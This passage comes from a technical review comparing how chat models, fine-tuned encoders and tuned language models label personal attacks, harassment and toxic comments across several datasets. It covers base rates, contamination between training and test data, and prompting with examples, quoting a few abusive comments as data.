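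ChatGPT-4o did much worse than the other chat models. Goyal and colleagues noticed that its justifications often followed a template and relied on keywords such as "disgrace" and "he is". Their prompt may explain this, because it told each model to add its labels in a new column, as in a spreadsheet. ChatGPT can write and run a program to fill in a spreadsheet, so it may have used one to search for keywords instead of reading each sentence. This is a guess, but if it is right, the score of 0.45 is a poor guide to how GPT-4o would label sentences one at a time.

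The test has only 35 attacks, so changing a single label moves F1 by one or two points. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them on this test. DeepSeek's recall is 91% (95% confidence interval roughly 78% to 97%), and BERT's is 74% (roughly 58% to 86%). The evidence suggests that chat models beat BERT here, but it would take several hundred more attacks to be sure.

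### HateBERT and a tuned Llama

Goyal and colleagues began with HateBERT, which flagged nearly every sentence and did no better than chance. It caught 330 of the 350 attacks, but flagging the same number of sentences at random would have caught about 325. Its F1 was 0.27, the same as an annotator would get by flagging every sentence. HateBERT's classification head may not have been trained, so these scores aren't evidence that encoders in general struggle with debates.

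The researchers also tuned an open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with LoRA, training it in three passes on the same sentences as BERT. They conclude that tuning "further improves performance" and report that precision on attacks rose from 0.21 to 0.26 and false alarms fell from 46 to 31, while accuracy stayed at about 65%.

These scores leave out the sentences for which the model gave no usable answer. There were 45 of them before tuning and 86 (more than a third of the test) after. The counts below, recalculated from the published scores, cover all 224 sentences.

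| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 45 | 86 |
| Correct labels | 117 | 90 |
| Attacks found (of 35) | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks called harmless | 16 | 17 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 46 | 31 |
| Harmless sentences left unflagged | 105 | 79 |

Tuning reduced the number of correct labels by 27. False alarms also fell, mostly because the tuned model left more harmless sentences unlabeled. Before tuning, the model labeled 151 harmless sentences and flagged 30% of them. After tuning, it labeled 110 and flagged 28%.

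The gain in precision has the same cause. The model gave an answer for 28 attacks both before and after tuning, but for fewer harmless sentences after tuning. Attacks therefore rose from 16% to 20% of the sentences it answered, which would have made even random flagging more precise.

Counting every missing answer as "harmless", as a moderation system might, raises the attack-class F1 slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. But flagging all 224 sentences as attacks would have scored 0.27, so the model was of little use either way.

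The training method may explain the missing answers. If the model was trained mostly to predict debate text, as its high loss suggests, it may have learned to continue a transcript instead of answering a question. Other researchers have tuned open models successfully, so the problem is probably this training run rather than LoRA.

### Wikipedia comments

Yue and Vance tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model, on the Wikipedia discussions in Conversations Gone Awry. Of the 5,340 comments they used, 10.9% (about 580) were personal attacks, more than 16 times the number in the debate test. They asked Haiku whether each comment contained an insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remark aimed at a person, and told it that disagreement, criticism of edits and "firm but civil language" did not count.

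Haiku's labels agreed with the gold labels at a kappa of 0.65. Yue and Vance don't give its precision or recall on this corpus, but the base rate and kappa are enough to work out F1 within a narrow range. Let z be the base rate, q the flag rate and t the share of comments that are attacks and that Haiku flagged. Then

A = 1 − z − q + 2t

E = zq + (1 − z)(1 − q)

F1 = 2t / (z + q)

Here A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. With z = 0.109 and a kappa of 0.65, Haiku's flag rate determines t and therefore F1. If Haiku flagged as many comments as the raters did, its F1 for the attack class was 0.69. At any other possible flag rate, its F1 was between 0.67 and 0.70.

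This is a respectable score on a corpus where about one comment in nine is an attack. The raters had read the whole conversation, while Haiku was given each comment alone, so some of its errors may come from replies whose hostility is clear only from the preceding comment. Haiku also tends to flag harmless comments that contain "you", a word that is common on pages where editors address one another.

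Detoxify did much better on the same comments, with a kappa of 0.91, but several things favored it. Yue and Vance set its threshold so that it flagged as many comments as the raters did. They also warn that the Wikipedia comments it was trained on may overlap with the test, so it may have been trained on some of the answers. The corpus also probably has too few of the attacks that Perspective misses, and Detoxify is likely to miss those too because it was trained on similar data. A fair test would use Wikipedia comments written after Detoxify's release in 2020 and chosen without a classifier.

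Haiku's agreement with the raters was lower in most of the other corpora, even when Yue and Vance asked the question that matched the gold labels. Its kappa was 0.47 for abuse in Reddit threads, 0.44 for hate speech in another set of Reddit conversations and 0.25 for toxicity in news comments. The kappa for hate speech on Gab, 0.66, was the only one about as high as that for personal attacks.

Personal attacks may be easier to recognize than toxicity, since an insult aimed at a person is more concrete than rudeness likely to make someone leave a discussion. But the gold labels also differ. A Wikipedia comment counted as an attack only if all three raters agreed, while a news comment could count as toxic if two of four raters said so, so the Wikipedia attacks are probably more clear-cut.

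### YouTube comments

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tests the labeling of harassment, a category slightly broader than personal attack. Two raters labeled 5,080 comments on four YouTube videos. They called a comment harmful if it contained bullying, sustained harassment, a severe personal insult or a death-related threat, and found 1,334 harmful comments (26.3%). The rate is high by design, because Muminovic kept only videos on which more than 20% of comments in a pilot sample were abusive.

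The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Each received one comment at a time and had to answer 0 or 1. The prompt asked about "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" without defining these terms, so it was looser than the raters' instructions.

| Model | Harmful comments found (of 1,334) | False alarms (of 3,746) | Precision | Recall | F1, harmful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
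| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 143 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 354 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With this many harmful comments, GPT-4.1's lead on these four videos is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models might well rank differently on other creators' videos. Claude and Gemini have similar F1 scores but would behave very differently on a platform, because Gemini found about 200 more harmful comments than Claude but also raised about 270 more false alarms.

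The paper's agreement figures are inconsistent. Muminovic reports that the two raters gave the same label to 91.0% of comments, with a kappa of 0.83. If each rater labeled about 26% of comments harmful, they would agree on 61% by chance, and 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, which is still good agreement.

The two raters settled their disagreements by discussion to produce the gold labels. Whenever they disagreed on a yes-or-no label, one of them had to match the final decision, so on average a rater matched the gold label on about 95.5% of comments. GPT-4.1 came close, matching on 93.0%, though the raters had the advantage of helping to decide the gold labels.

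The paper also compares the chat models with a fine-tuned BERT in a table that lists macro-F1 scores of 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.67 for BERT. These scores can't be meaningfully compared because, as Muminovic acknowledges, the BERT score comes from another study on another dataset. The chat models' scores are also mislabeled, since they are F1 for the harmful class alone. Based on the counts above, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is 0.91, and Claude (0.875) is marginally ahead of Gemini (0.873).

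### Which attacks do chat models miss?

Muminovic and a second reviewer read 200 comments on which the models and raters disagreed. Many of the missed attacks had no insulting words. Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which calls a video's creator insane by referring to the asylum in the Batman stories. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". All three models missed some comments that mocked people with clown emojis or false praise.

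Other comments were harmful mainly as part of a campaign, such as those urging everyone to ignore a creator until he lost his audience or broke down. One such comment may look like ordinary advice when the model's input doesn't include the dozens of others like it. The raters' definition included sustained harassment, which a single comment can rarely show, so some of these misses may be unavoidable without the rest of the thread.

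The false alarms were often comments that expressed strong feeling but no hostility toward anyone. Gemini flagged "please take care of yourself", and GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the raters considered ordinary criticism of a performance. Some cases are debatable. All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic", which the raters called harmless because it didn't single anyone out, but another pair of raters could easily have called it an insult.

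Models seemed to do better on implicit attacks in the debate study. Goyal and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 flagged sentences that hinted at corruption or incompetence without an explicit insult. Politicians' insinuations may be easier to recognize than YouTube jokes, because a debate sentence that hints at corruption is usually aimed at the opponent. The models were also newer than Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which may explain the difference. No model was tested in both studies, so the two explanations can't be separated.

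### What would happen at realistic base rates?

Scores were higher still in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (2025), which compared twelve language models with a graph neural network, a classifier that uses links between comments as well as their text. On personal attacks, Mistral Large had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. The graph network had the same F1, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.89.

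The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 45% of the comments in that test were attacks. At such a high base rate, flagging every comment would already give an F1 of 0.62. Across the four corpora, F1 rises in step with the base rate:

| Text | Model | Base rate | F1, abusive class | Harmless text flagged | Precision at a 0.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia conversations | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | about 0.69 | not reported | unknown |
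| Presidential debates | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 0.80 | 6.9% | 11% |
| YouTube comments | GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 0.86 | 3.8% | 17% |
| *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* | Mistral Large | about 45% | 0.88 | about 19% | 4% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that each model would find the same share of attacks and flag the same share of harmless comments in a random sample from Wikipedia, where only 0.9% of comments are attacks. Most flags would then be wrong for every model in the table whose false-alarm rate is known. GPT-4.1 would raise about five false alarms for each attack it found, and Mistral Large would raise more than twenty.

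Base rates can also change how models compare. In the same test, Mistral Large had an F1 of 0.88 and Amazon's Nova Lite had only 0.73. Nova Lite scored lower because it found just 61% of the attacks, but it flagged only about 4% of harmless comments. If attacks were as rare as in the debates, both models would have an F1 of roughly 0.65 to 0.67, and a researcher would gain nothing by choosing Mistral Large.

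The classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built in 2017 reached a precision of 63% at that base rate. This doesn't prove that it was better than today's chat models, because the researchers chose its threshold to suit such data. Most comments on an ordinary Wikipedia page are also easier to recognize as harmless than those in a heated argument, so the chat models would probably raise fewer false alarms on such pages than the table suggests. To match the classifier's precision, they would still need a false-alarm rate about a tenth of GPT-4.1's on YouTube.

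One way to flag fewer harmless comments is to ask for a 0-to-100 rating and flag only the highest-rated comments. Another is to combine models. In Muminovic's test, the three models made mostly different mistakes, and only 12 harmless comments were flagged by all three. A rule that flagged a comment only when all three models did would therefore have flagged 0.3% of harmless comments, about the same as the 2017 classifier. It would have found between 44% and 72% of the harmful ones, depending on how much the models' misses overlapped.

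## Which is more accurate when labeled training data exist?

A model fine-tuned on a dataset's own labels is usually more accurate than a chat model given only written instructions. The presidential debates dataset was an exception, but BERT had only about 280 attacks to learn from. Most of the datasets below have thousands of labeled examples, and on these the fine-tuned model normally scores higher, sometimes by more than 20 points of F1.

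Part of that lead comes from the choice of test data. Researchers usually test a fine-tuned classifier on comments labeled by the same raters, under the same instructions, as its training data, so it can score higher by learning those raters' habits as well as by recognizing abuse. The lead shrinks a lot when the test comments come from a dataset that the classifier never trained on.

### One model for 36 datasets

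In the largest comparison, published in August 2026, Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO, a Qwen3-4B model they tuned on 36 English datasets. The test covered 17 tasks from nine of those datasets, using examples held out of training. They compared HIPPO with Qwen3-4B tuned separately on each of the nine datasets, with GPT-5-mini given prompts, and with the best published score for each task. Of those 17 published scores, 13 came from encoders.

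The table shows the averages and five of the tasks. The scores for individual tasks are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Task | What the model must decide | HIPPO | Tuned separately | GPT-5-mini | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval A | Is the tweet offensive? | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| EDOS A | Is the post sexist? | 83.7 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 88.4 |
| HatEval A | Is the tweet hateful toward women or immigrants? | 56.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
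| HateXplain | Is the post hateful, offensive or neither? | 69.5 | 69.1 | 40.8 | 69.9 |
| HatEval B | Is the target one person? Is the tweet aggressive? | 80.0 | 77.8 | 35.0 | 62.0 |
| All 17 tasks | | 70.3 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 68.5 |

Every model scores about 90 on OffensEval A. Its tweets come from OLID, whose definition counts any swear word as offensive, so many of them are easy to label. HateXplain is much harder for GPT-5-mini, which scores 40.8, while random guessing would score about 33. The best published system on HateXplain is a BERT model that scores 69.9, and HIPPO scores about the same. HateXplain requires distinguishing "hateful" from "offensive", and the boundary between the two varies across datasets.

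The average over all 17 tasks overstates HIPPO's advantage over GPT-5-mini at detecting whether a text is abusive. Five of the tasks ask only a yes-or-no question (whether a text is offensive, hateful, misogynous or sexist), and on these HIPPO averages 78.2 and GPT-5-mini 74.6. On the ten tasks that ask for finer labels, such as the type of sexism or the kind of target, HIPPO averages 67.4 and GPT-5-mini 50.5. GPT-5-mini also did badly on the other two tasks, which involve rewriting toxic text and marking toxic words.

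GPT-5-mini also had less information than HIPPO, because its prompts named the categories without defining them. For instance, a "targeted" tweet in HatEval B is one aimed at an individual, while other datasets also count tweets aimed at groups. HIPPO could learn this rule from thousands of labeled tweets, but GPT-5-mini could not, and a person who read the same prompt would probably make the same mistake. GPT-5-mini is also the small version of GPT-5, and a larger chat model might have done better.

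GPT-5-mini beat HIPPO on three tasks, and the untuned Qwen model did too on all three. Two of the tasks are to decide whether an offensive text has a target, in datasets where 85% to 88% of the training examples do. HIPPO probably learned to answer "targeted" nearly every time, which is usually correct but gives a poor macro-F1. The third task is HatEval A, where HIPPO scored 56.8 and untuned Qwen 58.1. HatEval's training tweets evidently didn't help HIPPO, perhaps because they differ from the test tweets.

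HIPPO's lead over the best published systems is less robust than its lead over GPT-5-mini. It scores higher than the published systems on only seven of the 17 tasks, and its higher average depends on three of those, where it leads by 18 to 31 points. The separately tuned Qwen models also beat the published scores on those three tasks by at least 15 points, so the published systems probably were weak there or were scored differently. On the other 14 tasks, the published systems average 71.3 and HIPPO averages 68.6. Several of the published systems combine the outputs of multiple models built for a single task. It is useful that HIPPO, one fairly small model, performs roughly as well as they do, but this doesn't show that language models are now more accurate than encoders.

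Pooling the datasets helped. HIPPO beat the separately tuned models on 14 of 17 tasks, by 2.3 points on average. Edman and colleagues attribute some of the gain to overlapping categories. For example, "discredit" in a dataset of misogynous tweets is defined much like "derogation" in a dataset of sexist posts, so examples of either help the model learn both.

### Does a larger model do better?

A 32-billion-parameter version of HIPPO averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than the 4-billion version. The larger version gained 5 or 6 points on some of the finest distinctions and beat the published record on 11 tasks, compared with seven for the 4-billion version. A 0.6-billion version averaged 29.4, often worse than guessing, because it frequently gave answers that weren't permitted.

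That failure probably has more to do with the output format than with the model's size. In *From BERT to Owen*, Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) tuned an even smaller Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to decide only whether a text was hateful. It slightly outscored the two encoders tuned on the same data, DistilBERT and a version of RoBERTa. The study is small and uses one artificially balanced corpus, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models. Still, it suggests that a tiny language model can learn a yes-or-no label.

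The choice of base model also made little difference. Edman and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 69.5, and with Phi-4-mini, which averaged 67.2. Llama 3.2 3B got worse with tuning in the debate study, but the choice of model probably did not cause that decline.

### Other tests of tuning against prompting

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Fine-tuned models consistently did better than prompted ones, often even when they were smaller. Fine-tuned language models did best on fake news and political bias, while encoders did best on harmful tweets and hyperpartisan news. The prompted models included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B, which are open models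 from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Edwards and Camacho-Collados on 16 text classification datasets, in which fine-tuned encoders also beat few-shot prompting on most tasks.

The size of the gap can depend heavily on what the label means. *NLPeace@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (Göttfert, Huber and Mariani, 2025) describes an entry in a German competition built on about 11,500 tweets from the network of an extremist group. The entry addressed two yes-or-no questions, with about 7,000 to 8,000 training tweets for each. One was whether a tweet showed a disturbingly positive attitude to violence, and the other was whether it called on people to do something, such as bring ten friends to tomorrow's demonstration.

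On the test tweets, a fine-tuned German BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.76 for approval of violence and 0.78 for calls to action. Mixtral, an older open chat model given four examples in its prompt, had 0.71 and 0.54. It was only 5 points behind on approval of violence, which most people would recognize from a short description, but 24 points behind on calls to action. Many calls to action are harmless in the everyday sense, so a model has to learn from the labels, or from a very clear definition, that they count.

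A better chat model might have closed the smaller gap. During development, Göttfert and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-32B with the organizers' prompt, and it scored 0.76 on violence, the same as BERT's final result. They didn't enter it because they wanted to present their own prompts. The two scores come from different samples of tweets, so they are at most a rough tie.

### What carries over to a new dataset?

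Platforms and research teams rarely have thousands of labels for exactly the comments they want to classify, so they are more likely to use a model that someone else tuned on other comments. To simulate this, Edman and colleagues trained nine more versions of HIPPO, each without the training data from one test dataset, and tested each version on that dataset.

The bottom row of the table is as published. The other two are averages calculated from the published scores.

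| Tasks | Qwen, untuned | Tuned, test dataset left out | Tuned on all datasets | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no questions about abuse | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| Ten finer classification tasks | 44.9 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 55.3 |

Full training raised the average score by 19.9 points. Training on the other datasets accounted for 6.0 of these, and the remaining 13.9 required labels from the test dataset itself. Without those labels, the tuned model did about as well as GPT-5-mini (56.4 against 55.3), so HIPPO's lead over GPT-5-mini comes almost entirely from training on labels from each test dataset's raters.

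Raters' habits explain only part of the 13.9 points. Some datasets use categories that appear nowhere else, such as detailed types of sexism, and a model will do poorly on a category missing from its training data. The five yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem because similar questions occur throughout the training data. On these questions, a dataset's own labels added 5.0 points and the other datasets' labels added 5.8, so more than half of what the model learned about recognizing abuse carried over from other datasets.

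Tuning a model on labels from other datasets can also lower its scores. On six of the 17 tasks, the version tuned without the dataset being tested scored lower than the untuned model. Three of the six involve deciding whether a text is targeted, and on one of those the score fell from 63.4 to 44.0. Edman and colleagues suspect differences in the guidelines or in how the texts were collected. Tuning on English also lowered the model's classification scores in other languages, although a more lightly tuned version, trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset, stayed competitive with the untuned model in those languages.

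Ready-made classifiers show how much the choice of test matters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, ran four of them on four hate speech benchmarks and published these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet (text written by language models) | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain (Twitter, Gab) | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
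| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (YouTube, Twitter, Reddit) | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

Detoxify comes last on three benchmarks and first on the fourth. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta tuned as a safety filter, comes first on two and last on Measuring Hate Speech. Differences in base rates are less likely to reverse the ranking than to raise or lower all the scores on a benchmark. Anyone who chose a classifier from a single benchmark could easily pick the worst one for their own comments.

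PersonaHate also includes new classifiers trained on synthetic hate speech, which approached the scores of prompted commercial chat models on the four benchmarks. This fits the HIPPO result, since trained classifiers seem to have much less of an advantage over prompting when no model was trained on the test dataset.

Girón and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their ten-question checklist with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually scored higher when the training and test comments came from the same dataset, though its advantage was smaller with larger models. When the comments came from different datasets, the checklist's scores fell less, and with some training sets it matched or beat the tuned model. The checklist's decision tree uses only ten yes-or-no answers, which leaves it little room to learn a dataset's quirks. Fully tuned models process every word, and earlier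 research that Girón and colleagues review found that they rely heavily on keywords.

Model size may matter more for transfer to other datasets than for accuracy within one. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn text into vectors, on hate speech that avoids slurs. Larger models did better on unfamiliar datasets. A simple classifier on top of NV-Embed, the largest of these models, transferred better than a fully fine-tuned small model.

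Tuning can also reduce one kind of error while making other results worse. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested open language models on short sentences written to check specific abilities in Southeast Asian languages. After tuning on hate speech from social media, every model had higher precision, meaning that false alarms made up a smaller share of the sentences it flagged. Some other results got worse, which the paper attributes to training datasets with an uneven mix of hateful and harmless posts.

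### When the test answers leak into training

All of these comparisons assume that the model wasn't trained on the test comments. Researchers call it contamination when it was, and Edman and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In text contamination, the model was trained on the comment but not on its label, which is very likely for public tweets. In text-label contamination, it was trained on both, so it can repeat the label from memory.

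The German competition shows how large the effect of the second kind can be. Göttfert and colleagues compared their models on a "trial" set of about 1,000 tweets for each question, and learned only after the deadline that these tweets were also in the training data. The table gives their trial and final test scores in macro-F1.

| Model and question | Trial set (in the training data) | Test set (new tweets) |
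|---|---|---|
| German BERT, violence | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| German BERT, calls to action | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral, violence | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral, calls to action | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Mixtral had not been trained on either set for this task, and its scores barely changed, while BERT lost 22 points on violence and 7 on calls to action. BERT had seemed to lead Mixtral by 28 points on violence before the test, but its true lead was 5.

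Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, report scores that are even harder to believe. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of two 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA and Vicuna, and tested them on nine datasets. Within datasets, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, which is far closer agreement than human raters reach with one another on such material. The scores hardly fell when the training and test data came from different sources. For example, a classifier trained on Reddit comments reached 0.992 on Gab.

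Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each classifier on the whole dataset, including the 2,000 comments they had trained it on. They also suspect that some datasets were part of the language models' pre-training, and they could not reproduce their results three months later. But the overlap between training and test data can't be the main explanation. In the Gab data, the 2,000 comments are only 6% of the total, so even if a classifier had memorized them all, its score would barely rise.

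Another possible cause, which they don't discuss, is the input format. Before computing the vectors, they put each comment into a template with fields for an instruction, an input and an output. In their fine-tuning data, the output field held the label, "HATEFUL" or "NEUTRAL". If their program also filled in that field for the test comments, the vectors were computed from text that included the label. This would explain why even untuned models scored almost perfectly. Whatever the cause, these scores shouldn't count as evidence that tuned models transfer well.

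Leaks between training and evaluation data can be less obvious. Mon Gomis and colleagues describe balancing their two classes, partly by duplicating comments from the smaller one, before setting aside 30% of the data for validation. Copies of the same comment could therefore have ended up in both the training and validation sets.

HIPPO may also have been trained on some test comments. Edman and colleagues removed 25,147 duplicates from their training data, but several of the 36 datasets draw on the same platforms, so a test comment from one dataset could still appear in another's training set. They seem right to argue that contamination of the base model can't explain HIPPO's gain over untuned Qwen, because both start from the same weights. They also see no reason to think GPT-5-mini was trained on less of the test data than Qwen. GPT-5-mini's low score on HateXplain, a public dataset, suggests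 that it had not memorized those labels, or at least that it didn't use them.

### The Civil Comments figures

Contamination matters most for the comparison in which chat models appear to do worst against their competitors. Yue and Vance compared many annotators on the same news comments, about 7.6% of which are toxic according to the gold labels. In every row of the table except the second-to-last, the model flags about as many comments as the gold labels do. When the two counts are equal, the share of toxic comments found equals both the precision and the F1.

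| Annotator | What it learned from | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa toxicity classifier | three Jigsaw datasets, including Civil Comments | 73% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | Civil Comments | 73% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
| DistilBERT toxicity classifier | a tenth of the Civil Comments training file | 63% | 3.1% | 0.60 |
| CardiffNLP offensive-language classifier | tweets | 56% | 3.6% | 0.53 |
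| Detoxify, original version | Wikipedia comments | 54% | 3.8% | 0.50 |
| IMSYPP hate speech classifier | YouTube comments | 45% | 4.5% | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0-to-100 rating | instructions only | 38% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 0-to-100 rating | instructions only | 37% | 5.2% | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, token probability | instructions only | 36% | 5.3% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, option letter (flags 22.3%) | instructions only | 65% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
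| Dynabench hate speech classifier | hate speech examples | 18% | 6.7% | 0.11 |

Yue and Vance ran the 0-to-100 ratings and Llama on a 5% sample, where Haiku's kappa with option letters was 0.24 instead of 0.25. Matching the flag rate raised Haiku's kappa to 0.31, still less than half of RoBERTa's.

But RoBERTa's 0.71 isn't a fair measure of how it would do on new comments. The test comments come from the Civil Comments training file, and RoBERTa's makers trained it partly on that corpus, so it had probably learned from many of the same comments with the same labels. The same applies to the "unbiased" version of Detoxify. For comparison, one human rater has a kappa of only 0.43 against the majority of a comment's other raters. Gold labels based on about four votes are noisy, and a model can reproduce that noise only if it was trained on those labels.

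The DistilBERT classifier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its maker trained it on a tenth of the training file, so its training data included the labels of at most about one in ten test comments. Its kappa is 0.60. DistilBERT's smaller size and smaller training set could explain some of the difference from 0.71, so a well-trained classifier for this corpus would probably score between 0.60 and 0.71 on comments outside its training data.

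The original Detoxify scored 0.986 on the Wikipedia comments of Jigsaw's 2018 competition, close to the best entry's 0.989, according to Hanu in *unbiased toxic roberta*. Although it was trained without Civil Comments labels, it agreed with the gold labels on the news comments much better than either Claude model did.

### Better judgment or better imitation?

These results may mean that fine-tuned models are better at recognizing abuse, or that they are better at predicting how a particular group of raters will label text, including that group's mistakes and its own interpretation of words like "targeted".

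Imitation explains most of HIPPO's advantage over GPT-5-mini, since the advantage disappeared without access to the test datasets' labels. It also explains the gap on German calls to action and part of RoBERTa's kappa on the news comments.

The CardiffNLP classifier was trained on tweets, labeled by different raters using a different definition, but it still found 56% of the toxic news comments, while Sonnet found 38%. Training on the same raters' labels and definition therefore can't explain why the classifier did so well. The threshold can't explain it either, because all these models flagged the same number of comments. The classifier's ranking of the comments was closer than Sonnet's to the views of the people who rated them.

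Crowdworkers on different projects may share a rough sense of what is offensive, perhaps based largely on insults and swear words, and a classifier trained on any project's labels would learn it. Chat models may give more weight to tone or implication. If so, some of their "errors" are defensible readings of the written definition. Others are plainly errors, such as Haiku's tendency to flag harmless comments because they contain "you". Both kinds probably lower the chat models' kappa, which can't distinguish them because it counts every departure from the gold label equally.

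Training on human labels helps when the labels were made for roughly the task the classifier is used for. The Dynabench classifier was also trained on human labels, yet it agreed with the news raters less than any chat model did. It detects hate speech, and most rude comments on a news site aren't hateful.

Whether imitation is a fault depends on who the raters are. If a platform's own moderators labeled the training comments and the platform wants to apply their judgment, a model that copies them does what the platform needs. Close copying is much less useful if the labels came from anonymous crowdworkers years ago. A good way to tell the two readings apart would be to collect comments newer than all the models and have fresh raters label them using a written rule. The chat models would get the same rule, and the tuned classifiers would be tested against raters whose labels they weren't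 trained on. None of the comparisons above did this.

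## Do examples, definitions or reasoning improve a chat model's labels?

A chat model that hasn't been fine-tuned on labeled data depends on its prompt, so researchers have tried adding examples, definitions and context to the prompt, splitting the question into parts, and having the model reason before it answers.

The largest gains come when a prompt supplies information the model lacked, such as the answer format or a description of the video that a comment responds to. Splitting one broad question into narrower ones also seems to help, although the two main tests of this also changed other parts of the prompt. A reasoning mode made little difference in the most direct recent test.

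### Examples

*Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested four chat models on two sets of 1,000 texts, half of them hateful. One set came from a corpus of tweets that mostly express hatred indirectly, and the other from a corpus of social media posts labeled for bias and stereotypes. The few-shot prompt added one hateful and one harmless example, drawn at random from the same corpus. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

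| Model | Tweets, zero-shot | Tweets, two examples | Posts, zero-shot | Posts, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 72.2 | 26.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 73.2 | 37.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 76.1 |

The gains for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B are very large, but their zero-shot scores are suspiciously low. Kim and colleagues don't say which F1 they used. If it is macro-F1, a model that gave every text the same label would score 33. Llama 3 8B scored only slightly higher, so it may have given nearly every text the same label. Claude 3 Haiku scored lower, most likely because many of its replies were refusals or contained no usable label. If the scores are F1 for the hateful class, Claude 3 Haiku flagged very few texts when given no examples, and its 67.8 with examples is about what it would get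 by flagging every text.

On either reading, the two examples probably taught these models little about hate speech. They showed the models how to answer, and perhaps that "hateful" was a common answer. The examples were split evenly between hateful and harmless, which happened to match the split in the test data.

Edman and colleagues, who built HIPPO, had the opposite experience. They could not write a few-shot prompt that matched zero-shot prompting for Qwen3-4B, the model they later tuned. They don't give the few-shot scores, so the size of the loss is unknown. However, their program already accepted variants such as "Yes." for "yes", so examples had less to fix.

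*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) reports an older test in which the models made little use of the examples. The test covered tweets in five languages, and half the tweets were hateful. Answer format also mattered little here, because the label came from ten candidate words, such as "normal" or "racist", and the model did not have to learn a format.

Results in other languages are mixed. In *AfriHate* (2025), which covers languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Zulu, five examples raised the F1 of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 70B by about 20 points. Further examples added only about 3. InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, scored about 30 out of 100 with or without examples. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Ghorbanpour and colleagues in eight non-English languages, in which the best prompt style depended on the language.

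Examples have helped small models in some tests but made little difference in others. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025), the small study by Mon Gomis and colleagues, found that examples substantially improved small Qwen and Gemma models. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Llama 2 7B barely improved when given 4, 8 or 16 examples.

Most of these results would make sense if examples mainly taught the model the answer format and roughly how often to flag abuse. Models that already know the format would gain little, as would models too weak for the task. The gain would level off after a few examples, as it did in the African languages. If examples mainly taught the raters' standards, adding more should keep helping, because a handful can't cover many borderline cases. Researchers could test this explanation by reporting how many replies were unusable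 and by comparing AUC, which doesn't depend on the flag rate.

### Definitions and context

A written definition conveys the raters' standards more efficiently than examples do. In the Llama 2 7B test, defining both classes raised F1 by about 7% on average, more than any number of examples tested.

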